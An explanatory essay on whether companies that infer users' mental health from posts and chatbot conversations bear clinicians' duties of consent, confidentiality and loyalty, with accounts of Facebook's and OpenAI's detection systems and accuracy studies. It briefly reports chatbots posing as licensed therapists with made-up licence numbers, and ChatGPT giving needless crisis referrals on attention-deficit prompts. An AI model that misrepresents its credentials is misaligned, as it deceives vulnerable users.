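# Consent, diagnosis and the duties of platforms that infer users' mental health

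## What clinical ethics codes require, and whom they bind

Social networks, phone apps and chatbot companies can infer from what people write and do that they may be depressed, psychotic or suicidal. Psychological inference means drawing a conclusion about a person's mental state or disorder from behaviour data that the person did not supply for that purpose. Usually software does this, and no clinician is responsible for the result. Psychologists and psychiatrists reach similar conclusions, but they are bound by clinical ethics codes, the rules that a health profession enforces on its members. These codes require them to ask permission, keep what they learn confidential and put the patient's interest before their own. Clinicians, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a company that makes the same inference has the same duties to its users.

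In an invented but ordinary case, Ruth uses a social network mostly to message friends. For three weeks she writes between one and four in the morning that she cannot sleep, that food has no taste, and that she no longer sees the point of going to work. The company's software compares her wording and the times she writes with patterns from other accounts and labels her account "possible depression". Ruth did not ask for this assessment and does not learn of it. The company might use the label to show her a helpline number or to choose advertisements for her, or it might never use it.

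Clinicians use different terms for judgements of different weight, and none exactly fits Ruth's mark. A diagnosis is a qualified person's judgement, after an adequate examination, that someone meets the criteria for a disorder. Screening is a quick test to identify people who may have a condition and should be examined further. A family doctor who hands out the PHQ-9, a nine-question form about the past two weeks, is screening for depression, and a high score means the doctor should assess the patient further. A risk flag is an automated mark that a user or message may show danger, such as suicidal intent, without naming a disorder. Ruth's mark goes further than a risk flag because it names a disorder, but it is not a diagnosis because nobody examined her. It most resembles a screening result, although a proper screening programme provides a follow-up examination and the platform does not.

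### What a psychologist would owe her

Suppose Ruth had instead gone to a psychologist, who read the same messages and also concluded that she might be depressed. In the United States, the usual rulebook would be the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). The association adopted this code in 2002 and last amended it in 2016, with effect from January 2017, and it is still in force in late 2026. In December 2024, a task force finished a draft of its replacement, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024). The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) relayed a count of more than 2,650 comments on the draft. The convention programme for August 2026, the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still lists a session on the "current draft".

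The code in force would have required Ruth's psychologist to get her informed consent before starting. Informed consent is voluntary permission from a competent person who understands what the clinician proposes. Standard 3.10 requires it for assessment as well as therapy, including work done "via electronic transmission". Standard 9.03 adds what the psychologist has to explain before an assessment, including its purpose, any third parties involved and the limits of confidentiality. Standard 9.03 would still apply if the psychologist called the exercise a screening, because it covers "assessments, evaluations, or diagnostic services".

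Psychologists may, however, test someone without express consent when the law mandates the test, when one purpose is to assess whether the person can make decisions, or when consent is implied because testing is a routine activity of an institution. The code's example of implied consent is a job applicant who voluntarily agrees to an assessment. The applicant knows about the test, so the example doesn't clearly cover a platform that infers users' mental health without their knowledge.

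Psychologists must base their opinions on information sufficient to support them and, with narrow exceptions, on an examination of the person (standard 9.01). They must use instruments whose validity and reliability researchers have established for the population in question, or else describe the limitations of the result (9.02). They are responsible for how they apply and interpret a test, even if they use an automated scoring service (9.09). They must also take reasonable steps to see that the person gets an explanation of the results, unless the nature of the relationship rules this out, as in some security screenings, and the person was told so in advance (9.10). Perhaps the plainest difference between Ruth's two situations is that the psychologist would have to make sure someone told her the results, while the company has no such duty.

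Confidentiality is the duty not to share what one learned in a relationship of trust, except for recognised reasons. The American Psychological Association's ethics code calls it a "primary obligation", and psychologists normally discuss its limits and the foreseeable uses of the information at the outset. Ruth's psychologist could share the conclusion if Ruth agreed. Without her agreement, the psychologist could share it only if the law required it or permitted it for a valid purpose. The code's examples of valid purposes are providing needed services, consulting other professionals, protecting someone from harm and obtaining payment for the psychologist's work. The code introduces these examples with "such as", so other purposes may be valid, but advertising would not fit well among them.

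A duty of loyalty is a duty to act in another person's interest and not to let one's own interest compete with it. The psychologists' code has no rule by that name, but several of its standards together require something similar. Psychologists must turn down a professional role when a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or to expose the client to harm or exploitation (3.06). They must avoid holding a second role towards the same person where that carries similar risks (3.05), and they must not exploit people over whom they have authority, including patients (3.08). A psychologist may still earn a living from treating Ruth, as long as they agree on fees early. But the psychologist must avoid any interest that distorts their judgement or gives them a reason to use Ruth for a purpose other than her treatment.

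The American Psychological Association's proposed technology standards do not bind anyone yet. Under them, psychologists who develop or use artificial intelligence would have to make reasonable efforts to establish or review evidence that it is valid for the intended use. They would also have to tell clients when they use tools that record health data in real time, including data that predicts future behaviour. Researchers could not use social media posts for sensitive research if the people who wrote them had not consented and would not reasonably have understood that the posts could be used this way. Psychologists could no longer search for their clients online without telling them, unless the setting specifically warrants it, as some forensic work does. If this rule comes into force, a psychologist who treated Ruth and looked up her accounts without telling her would breach it.

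### The rules for psychiatrists

Psychiatrists are physicians, and the American Psychiatric Association adheres to the American Medical Association's nine Principles of Medical Ethics, which it interprets in annotations for psychiatry. It still lists the 2013 edition of the annotated text as current. The association is separate from the American Psychological Association, which has the same initials.

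The nine principles fit on a page and are much less detailed than the psychologists' standards. They require a physician to provide competent care, make relevant information available to patients, and safeguard their "confidences and privacy within the constraints of the law". No principle is devoted to informed consent, which psychiatrists address in the annotations. The physicians' wording on loyalty is stronger than the psychologists', however. A physician caring for a patient must "regard responsibility to the patient as paramount", which demands much more than avoiding roles that might impair one's objectivity.

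The American Psychiatric Association's *Opinions of the Ethics Committee on The Principles of Medical Ethics* (2025), which collects replies to members' questions since 1973, shows how that works when money is involved. One psychiatrist asked about advising a patient to make an investment that would earn the psychiatrist a finder's fee. "Clearly, no," the committee answered, citing an annotation that tells psychiatrists to guard against exploiting information from patients and not to use their position to influence patients in ways unrelated to treatment. Another wanted to take grateful patients on a book tour, with their consent and at the publisher's expense. The committee objected because it thought the patients were probably agreeing in order to please their doctor, and that the personal gain outweighed the benefit of educating the public. In a third reply, it told clinicians not to ask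 their own patients for donations to the clinic, because the request would bring the institution's needs into a fiduciary relationship, in which the stronger party must act for the other's benefit.

These replies are the committee's views, not official positions of the association, but they show how broad the duty is. The committee found the book tour exploitative even though the patients had agreed to it and might have enjoyed it. A psychiatrist who used Ruth's low mood to time a sales pitch would have a much weaker case.

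### What the duties are for

The best-known account of the values behind such rules is *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, first published in 1979. It organises medical ethics around four principles: respect for autonomy (people's capacity to decide about their own lives), beneficence (doing people good), non-maleficence (not harming them) and justice (sharing out benefits, burdens and risks fairly). Each principle holds unless another outweighs it in a particular case, and there is no fixed ranking among them. Informed consent mainly serves autonomy. The demand for a sound basis serves non-maleficence, because a wrong label can lead to the wrong treatment or to shame, and the demand for tests that work on people like the patient serves justice. Confidentiality protects autonomy by leaving patients in control of who knows. It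 also serves beneficence because, as the American Psychological Association explains in its draft, psychological services work only as well as clients trust the psychologist's discretion. The rules on conflicts of interest serve both beneficence and non-maleficence, because a person in distress will find it hard to notice when the helper has started acting in someone else's interests.

The four principles can conflict in a single case. If Ruth wrote that she meant to kill herself and asked her psychologist to tell nobody, autonomy would be a reason to stay silent and beneficence might be a reason to make a phone call. The code in force permits disclosure to protect a client from harm where the law allows it, so it leaves much of the weighing to the psychologist.

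The psychologists' code opens with five General Principles of its own, the first of which is "Beneficence and Nonmaleficence". The American Psychological Association describes these principles as aspirations that should not form the basis for sanctions, and only the code's numbered standards are enforceable. If Ruth wanted to complain about her psychologist, she would have to point to a breach of a standard, such as missing consent under standard 9.03, and not just argue that the psychologist had done her too little good.

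### How the codes bind

Ethics codes bind people most simply through membership. Anyone who joins the American Psychological Association commits to its standards and enforcement procedures, and not having read the code is no defence. The association can expel members and notify other bodies of the expulsion. The American Psychiatric Association similarly has jurisdiction only over its United States and Canadian members who also belong to a district branch, though anyone with personal knowledge of the circumstances may file a complaint. The Maryland Psychiatric Society's *Ethics Information* gives the penalties as reprimand, suspension of membership and expulsion. These hurt a psychiatrist's reputation, but a psychiatrist who loses membership can still see patients as long as their licence is intact.

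A licence therefore binds clinicians more strongly than association membership does. States license psychologists and physicians, and a state board can discipline people who never joined an association. Some boards adopt the association's wording. Georgia's rules for psychologists, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces, repeat the association's standard on delegating work almost word for word. In Australia, by contrast, the national regulator has applied its own code to every psychologist since 1 December 2025, while the Australian Psychological Society continues to govern its members by a different one, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology's *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*.

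Most of these duties begin with a professional relationship, so even a licensed member does not owe them to everyone. Psychologists discuss the limits of confidentiality with the people and organisations "with whom they establish a scientific or professional relationship", and physicians owe paramount responsibility to a patient while caring for that patient. Outside emergencies, physicians may choose whom to serve. The psychologists' code also excludes private conduct. If one of the friends who received Ruth's messages were a psychologist and privately thought that she sounded depressed, the code would require nothing of that friend, even though the friend had made the same inference as the software from the same words, and had probably made it better.

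The American Psychological Association did not intend its ethics code as a basis for civil liability, and a finding that a psychologist broke a standard does not by itself decide a lawsuit. Patients who want compensation sue for malpractice.

### Why a platform ordinarily stands outside

The company that runs Ruth's social network has no licence to practise psychology, so no licensing board can suspend it. It belongs to neither association, and their ethics committees judge only individual professionals. Ruth is not its patient; she accepted the terms of service for a messaging product, and neither side proposed an assessment. Health privacy law in the United States usually does not cover such a company either, because it applies mainly to health-care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them.

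*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of forensic psychiatry, draws the same contrast for chatbots. A licensed professional who violates confidentiality faces serious professional and legal consequences, while companies that offer general-purpose chatbots do not hold themselves to that standard. They also lack clinical oversight, in which a qualified clinician has authority over an assessment and is answerable for it. Any oversight they do have often comes after a crisis. The editorial contrasts general-purpose chatbots with purpose-built therapy apps such as Wysa, which mental health professionals helped to design and which its makers present as an addition to a licensed professional's care. Helping to design an app is some clinical involvement, but it falls far short of being answerable for what the app concludes about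 an individual user.

Licensing law can also reach a company, because states forbid practising without a licence. In June 2025 a coalition of consumer organisations asked the attorneys general of all fifty states and the District of Columbia, together with the Federal Trade Commission, to investigate Character.AI and Meta for what it called the "unlicensed practice of medicine". Journalists had found that the two companies' chatbots would present themselves as licensed therapists and make up licence numbers. The complaint rests largely on these false credentials. The editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* notes that companies can avoid the issue by describing their products as coaching, life advice or support. Such a complaint would apply even less to Ruth's platform, which never offered her help and marked her account without telling her.

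The codes do bind some people who work at such companies. The psychologists' code covers the development of assessment instruments and the design of programmes, so a psychologist who built the depression software would be acting in a professional role. They would have to validate it with sound methods (standard 9.05), avoid promoting the use of psychological assessment techniques by unqualified people (9.07), and take reasonable steps to correct or limit any misuse of their work by others that they learned about (1.01). If the employer's demands conflicted with the code, standard 1.03 would oblige the psychologist to explain the conflict, state their commitment to the code and take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict. The employer would have no obligation to listen, and any sanction would fall on the psychologist. No ethics committee could order the company to tell Ruth about the mark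 or to delete it.

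## How platforms infer mental states, and how often they are wrong

The label on Ruth's account was the last step of a process that people at the company had designed. They chose which behaviour data to use, in her case her wording and when she wrote. They gathered examples from other users and sorted them by some stand-in for those users' actual mental health. They used the sorted examples to train a classifier, a program that scores new data by how closely it resembles each group. They picked a threshold, the score above which the software marks a message or an account. They also decided whether an employee would check the marks, and what the company would do about the ones that remained.

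The labels used to train a classifier deserve the most suspicion, because the classifier reproduces whatever distinction they contain. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) lists three common sources: medical records, clinical questionnaires, and users' own statements, such as "I was diagnosed with depression". A company can add a fourth, an employee's judgement of whether a post looks serious. All four have gaps. A questionnaire score is only a screening result. Medical records omit people who never saw a doctor, and public statements omit people who keep their diagnosis to themselves. An employee has only the post to go on. If Ruth's platform trained its software on users who had announced a diagnosis, then "possible depression" means that she writes like people who announce one.

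### Facebook's detection of suicidal posts

In 2017, Facebook began using machine learning to find posts by people who might be suicidal. That November, it started extending the system beyond the United States, though not to the European Union, according to Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017). The fullest technical account is *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018), by Facebook's engineers. Facebook added a note in 2021 that this account might be outdated, so it may not describe today's system.

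Users could already report a friend's worrying post, and trained staff reviewed the reports. The engineers first tried a list of words and phrases that experts associate with suicide, but it was too crude, because people also write things like "I have so much homework I just wanna kill myself". They then trained a classifier on the old reports, with the reviewers' decisions as labels. The classifier was therefore trained to match staff members' readings of posts under Facebook's Community Standards. The engineers do not mention comparing these readings with clinicians' assessments of the people who wrote the posts, or with what later happened to them.

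The choice of negative examples mattered a great deal. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that an early version of the classifier flagged so many harmless posts that reviewers could not use it. The team had few suicidal posts to train it on and an almost unlimited supply of other posts, nearly all unrelated to suicide. The training data therefore included few harmless posts that sound alarming, such as jokes about homework. The team's solution was to add posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. These resembled suicidal posts, so the classifier could learn to tell the two apart.

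The first text classifier cut each post into chunks of varying length and counted how often each chunk appeared in the suicidal and the harmless examples. Chunks much more common in the suicidal posts got a positive weight, and those much more common in the harmless posts got a negative one. A new post's score depended on the weights of its chunks. Another classifier did the same for the comments under the post, because friends often know more than the post shows. "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the posts of people in imminent danger, and "I'm here for you" under less urgent posts.

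The engineers fed both scores into a random forest, a program that averages the results of many decision trees, along with the hour, the day of the week and the type of post. They later added neural networks that represent words by their meaning. In the version that worked best, features of the text accounted for about 80 percent of the importance, and circumstances such as the number of reactions for the rest. Card says experts expect more suicidal thinking in the early hours of the morning and on Sundays. A system like this would probably have given some weight to Ruth's habit of writing between one and four, but much less than to what she wrote.

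If a post scored high enough, the software sent it to a trained reviewer. If the reviewer thought the person might be at risk, Facebook displayed helpline numbers and other support options the next time that person opened the site. In the most serious cases, Facebook could contact local authorities. The engineers combined several classifiers to "maximize recall", which means catching as many of the truly suicidal posts as possible, and relied on the reviewers to reject posts that had been flagged by mistake.

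Facebook also had to cover languages in which it had few examples. Its method places words with similar meanings close together, whatever the language, so a classifier trained on one language can score posts in another with little or no training data in the second. A psychologist who extended a test to other languages in this way would have to describe its limitations, but Facebook's users saw no such caution.

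None of these accounts gives an error rate. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) cites a Facebook product manager's claim that the software was more accurate than users' own reports, but the comparison means little without a figure for those reports. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), a company representative said that too much detail about the system could let people "play games" with it. That is a fair reason to keep the list of telling phrases private, but not to withhold the share of false flags, since nobody could use that number to fool the classifier.

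### OpenAI's detection of distress in ChatGPT

Facebook had to guess users' mental states from posts they wrote for their friends. OpenAI has richer material, because ChatGPT's users often describe their state of mind directly and at length. OpenAI also has more ways to act on what it infers. A chatbot can change the tone of its reply or suggest a crisis line, and OpenAI can switch a sensitive conversation to a different model. It can also alert a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's.

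According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company's staff write detailed guides, which they call taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations, and outside clinicians review them. The guides cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI uses them to train the model's replies and to measure how often such conversations occur. It counts a conversation as a case if it fits the description in a guide, without anyone examining the user.

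On this basis OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05 percent contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The categories overlap, so one person may appear in both. OpenAI said these initial estimates "may change materially", and it does not appear to have published newer ones.

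ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI. If the small 2025 percentages still held, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would write something that explicitly indicates suicidal planning or intent. These figures would count people whose words match a description, including some who are in danger and presumably some who are writing a novel. They would leave out anyone who planned suicide without mentioning it.

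OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the method makes mistakes: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI does not report the method's recall or the share of its flags that are correct.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score for mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926 between the August and October versions of the model. The score is the share of test conversations in which the model's reply stayed within OpenAI's rules. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult and showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, so the score does not measure how often the model treats healthy users as if they were ill.

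### Why most flags can be false

The trouble with rare conditions is mathematical, and it affects good tests as well as bad ones. A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, which engineers call recall. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of the whole group that actually has the condition. Together they determine the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have it:

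positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 users, or 0.15 percent, intend to kill themselves. This base rate is OpenAI's figure, although it counts conversations with certain indicators rather than confirmed intentions. Suppose also that a test has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. These accuracy figures are illustrative, as no company has published such numbers for its system.

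The test finds 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Of the 11,335 people it flags, 1,350 are true cases, so the positive predictive value is about 12 percent. Roughly seven of every eight flags are false, even though the test classifies about 99 percent of users correctly.

A company can improve that ratio by raising the threshold so that the software flags only the most alarming conversations, but it will then miss more people. The figures below are again illustrative and assume the same million users.

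| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases found | True cases missed | People wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 95% | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High | 60% | 99.9% | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The right threshold depends on what the company does with the result. If it only shows users a helpline number, the low threshold seems defensible, because 49,925 people will lose a few seconds and 1,470 may get something they need. If it plans to phone a user's relative, more than half of the calls would be mistaken even at the high threshold. Engineers who set the threshold are choosing which mistakes to accept, even when nobody in the company thinks of this as an ethical decision.

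The base rate matters as much as the test's accuracy. At OpenAI's 0.07 percent for psychosis or mania, the middle test would find 630 of the 700 true cases among a million users and wrongly flag 9,993 people, so the share of its flags that are correct would fall to about 6 percent. If a clinic gave the same test to 1,000 patients, one in five of whom had the condition, it would find 180 of the 200 cases and wrongly flag 8 of the other 800 patients, so 96 percent of its flags would be correct. People who go to a clinic have usually noticed that something is wrong, so the condition is more common among them than among all the users a platform scans. A company that wanted half its suicide flags to be correct, at 90 percent sensitivity, could wrongly flag only about one in 740 of the users who are not suicidal.

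OpenAI's system may be that good. The middle test flags 1.1 percent of all users, while OpenAI put the share with explicit suicidal indicators at 0.15 percent. If OpenAI simply counted its flags, it wrongly flagged at most 0.15 percent of users, so its specificity must be at least about 99.85 percent. If it corrected the count for expected errors, the specificity could be lower. But we cannot tell from the published estimate whether nearly all the flags were right or most of them were wrong.

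Human review works like a further test on the people already flagged. If reviewers looked at the 11,335 flags from the middle threshold, kept nine out of ten true ones and dismissed nine out of ten false ones, they would pass on 1,215 true cases and about 1,000 false ones. The positive predictive value would rise from 12 to 55 percent, but the reviewers would also have dismissed 135 people who were suicidal. The workload is a larger obstacle, because at a billion users the middle threshold produces more than 11 million flags. That may be why Facebook's engineers worried so much about sending reviewers false positives.

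### What researchers have measured

Companies rarely publish their error rates, so most public evidence of accuracy comes from academic experiments. In one of the earliest, *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), Munmun De Choudhury and colleagues studied 476 Twitter users and looked for signs of depression in the year before diagnosis. Their classifier was right about 68 percent of the time and identified 58 percent of the depressed users. In 2018, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues used a better measure of who was depressed. They compared the Facebook posts of 683 consenting emergency-department patients with their medical records, which showed that 114 had a diagnosis of depression. Given one patient with the diagnosis and one without, their model ranked the depressed patient higher 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results like these made the idea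 look promising, although neither model was close to the 99 percent specificity in the example above.

The most sobering test since then is *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022). Its 1,006 participants completed validated questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health, and shared a year of their Twitter activity. The researchers trained a model on 70 percent of the participants and tested it on the remaining 30 percent, which guards against a model that merely memorises its sample. De Choudhury's team had cross-validated within a single sample, which is more likely to overstate accuracy, though they also had about four times as many posts per person.

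The model accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation in people's depression scores, a correlation of 0.16. Age and gender, combined with randomly scrambled text, accounted for 3.9 percent, and replacing the scrambled text with real text raised this only to 4.5 percent. A year of someone's tweets therefore added very little to what their age and gender could predict.

The model was also bad at telling one condition from another. Kelley and colleagues had trained it on depression, but it predicted scores somewhat better for anxiety (4.1 percent) and for schizotypy, a tendency to unusual beliefs and perceptions (3.5 percent). Late-night tweeting was associated with more severe depression, but also with apathy, impulsivity, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and schizotypy. Ruth's software might therefore detect a real problem but misidentify the condition.

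When the researchers turned the task into a yes-or-no question, one version of the classifier flagged 52 percent of the people above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression and correctly left 63 percent of the others unflagged. If it were applied to 1,000 users of whom 100 were depressed, again an invented base rate, it would flag 52 of the 100 and 333 of the other 900. Of the flagged users, 13.5 percent would be depressed, compared with 10 percent of all users. A flag would therefore be only weak evidence that an individual such as Ruth was depressed.

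Many published studies report far better results, and Kelley and colleagues showed one reason why. Using the same participants, they counted people as depressed if their tweets contained keywords related to depression, instead of relying on the questionnaire. Accuracy rose from 57 to 83.6 percent. Most of that improvement was circular, because the classifier was now finding the kind of language that had defined the group. Only half of the people with those keywords met the questionnaire's cut-off for depression.

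Much of the field has this weakness. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 papers and found 119 adequately described data sets. Researchers knew about the users' disorders in only 16 of these. They had collected the other 103 by searching for keywords or phrases, and 68 of the 119 had neither such knowledge nor any clinical input into the labels. The review also describes an earlier experiment on schizophrenia, in which classifiers trained on self-disclosure did fairly well on data of the same kind but poorly on people whom clinicians had diagnosed. A high accuracy figure in this literature therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers decided who had a disorder.

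Kelley and colleagues' results are also limited because they studied only Twitter and used software that counted words in fixed categories, a much cruder method than a modern language model's. They suggested that private messages might carry a stronger signal than public posts.

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities. De Choudhury, who led the 2013 study, co-wrote it. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour donated about 2.4 million private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires. Ten language models received messages from a 30-day window and predicted each participant's answers. The researchers ran every prediction five times and took the median. The questionnaires cover matters close to depression, such as online bullying, talk about mental health, loss of sleep and a sense of belonging,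 but none measures depression itself.

The models did best on questions about events that show up in messages. With the best method for retrieving relevant messages, they matched the participant's answer exactly 85 percent of the time on questions about discrimination and 75 percent on questions about bad experiences with peers. They never exceeded 22 percent on questions about belonging or comparing oneself with others. The scales have different numbers of answer options, so these percentages are not strictly comparable, but the correlations show a similar pattern. They were between 0.27 and 0.38 for discrimination, bad peer experiences and talk about mental health. For the other five scales they were close to zero or negative, so the models could not identify which teenagers were worse off.

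Some predictions were close to people's actual scores but did not distinguish one person from another. On the scale for comparing oneself with others, the average prediction was 83 percent of the way to a perfect match, yet the correlation between predicted and actual scores was slightly negative. The models predicted scores near the middle for everybody. A company that reported only the 83 percent would badly mislead its users about what the software could do.

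Ding and colleagues also read 204 of the models' written reasoning traces to see where the errors came from. One model predicted a social support score of 3.8 based on friends' offers of comfort and practical help, but the participant's score was 0. Another treated affectionate emojis as proof of closeness and predicted the maximum of 7 for belonging, when the participant had scored 2. Some predictions were too low. One model put problematic internet use at 0 because it found no message linking social media to anxiety or withdrawal, but the participant had reported 3.33. Sometimes a model confused the people involved. One pooled suicidal remarks with replies to friends' disclosures and predicted a high score for a participant who had reported no suicidal communication.

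The study covered a small group of vulnerable young people. It used open-weight models, which the researchers could run inside a secure system, and the leading commercial models might do better. A better model would probably mix people up less often, but it is harder to see how it could determine whether a message meant to comfort someone had done so, unless the recipient wrote about it afterwards. Ding and colleagues propose that software should check whether the evidence supports an inference and, when it does not, decline to answer or ask the person. Nobody has yet evaluated that idea.

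### The people whom software misses

Most errors are false alarms because healthy users are so numerous, but a missed case can end in a death. Companies have trouble counting missed cases from their own records because the software never flagged those users. Outside testers avoid this problem by writing conversations for invented users, so they know what the software should find.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the largest recent test of this kind on a product for teenagers. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, released it in October, after OpenAI launched its teen mode on August 18. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four invented teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to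 an hour, and the parents' accounts received no alerts.

Accounts with weeks of such conversations did produce a few alerts. On one account before the launch, testers entered 541 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged serious enough to warrant crisis resources. The account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, 251 such prompts on another account also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topics concerned. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious any single conversation is.

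OpenAI objected that the tests did not reflect how the alerts work, because they can take hours to become active after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. A spokesperson said that most of the tests might have begun and ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI specified, and others for longer, so the objection explains only some of the missing alerts. The institute does not say how many accounts were in each group, so it is unclear how often the alerts failed. The pattern would also fit a deliberately high threshold, which spares most parents false alarms but means that some are not alerted when they should be.

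The institute also examined what ChatGPT told the teenagers themselves. The psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT provided one for 77 percent of these before the launch and 74 percent afterwards. On suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88 to 77 percent. Across the 201 prompts, the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused either change.

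Meanwhile, ChatGPT offered crisis resources on 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed it. A single threshold cannot fix both errors, because lowering it would add more needless referrals and raising it would miss more teenagers in danger. Before the launch, virtually all of ChatGPT's replies to the serious prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13 percent did. Losing these questions was unfortunate if messages alone leave as much unsettled as Ding and colleagues found.

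A chatbot that does not refer a user to help may still have detected the user's distress. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently did not direct users to help. In such cases the inference was sound, so engineers would have to fix how the system responds rather than how it detects distress, although the result is the same for a teenager who needed a hotline number.

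The hardest cases are still the ambiguous ones. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Facebook's engineers had the same problem with the joke about homework. A larger model does not remove the ambiguity, because someone who asks for help with a suicide note for a character in a story may just be writing a story.

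## When an inference amounts to a diagnosis, and what a clinician adds

Companies can answer complaints about wrong labels by saying that they never diagnose anybody. OpenAI writes only of "possible signs" of psychosis or mania. After a Florida pastor sued the company over medical advice, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for diagnosis, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). Depression is a good test of whether diagnostic standards are relevant to software that only flags people, because the disorder's criteria are public and Ruth's messages touch on several of them.

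### What a behaviour record can show about depression

Psychiatrists in the United States diagnose major depression using the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose current text dates from 2022. A person must have at least five of its nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, as a change from before, including low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment. They must not result from a drug or another illness, or be better explained by a psychotic disorder. The person must also never have had a manic or hypomanic episode, a period of abnormally high mood and energy, because that would point to bipolar disorder.

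| Criterion | What a behaviour record might contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | Sad or hopeless wording | Whether the mood lasts most of the day, nearly every day |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | Fewer messages, cancelled plans | Whether the person lost interest or moved to another app |
| Change in appetite or weight | A stray remark | Nearly everything |
| Disturbed sleep | Activity at night | Whether the person was trying to sleep |
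| Slowed or restless movement | Typing speed, movement sensors | Injury, a new phone, a cold room |
| Fatigue | Complaints of tiredness | The cause |
| Worthlessness or excessive guilt | Self-critical wording | Whether the guilt is out of proportion |
| Poor concentration | Typing errors, unfinished messages | Whether the person was just busy |
| Thoughts of death or suicide | Explicit statements | Whether they are meant, quoted or invented |
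| Distress or impairment | Missed appointments | How the person copes at home and at work |
| No better explanation | Usually nothing | Medicines, alcohol, thyroid disease, past mania |

Even sleep problems, which look like the easiest symptom to detect, take a lot of guesswork to infer from phone use. In *Ethical Dimensions of Digital Phenotyping Within the Context of Mental Healthcare*, D'Alfonso, Coghlan and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy client who suddenly starts using the phone in the middle of the night. The client could have insomnia or could be following a football tournament in another time zone. They call the step from phone use to insomnia an inference to the best explanation. A diagnosis needs at least two such inferences in a row, from phone use to bad sleep and from bad sleep to a disorder.

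Uncertainty builds up along such a chain. As an invented example, suppose that 60 percent of people who start using their phones at night sleep badly, and that depression affects 25 percent of people who sleep badly and 5 percent of people who sleep well. If night-time use is linked to depression only through sleep, the chance that one of these users is depressed is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 17 percent.

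Written complaints help less than one might expect. Ding and colleagues examined the evidence their models cited when completing a questionnaire about social media and sleep, and found that more than half consisted of remarks about difficulty sleeping. Yet the predicted scores had almost no correlation with the teenagers' own (about 0.05). The questionnaire covered whether social media interfered with sleep, which is narrower than insomnia, and a message sent at 2 a.m. is not enough to show whether it did.

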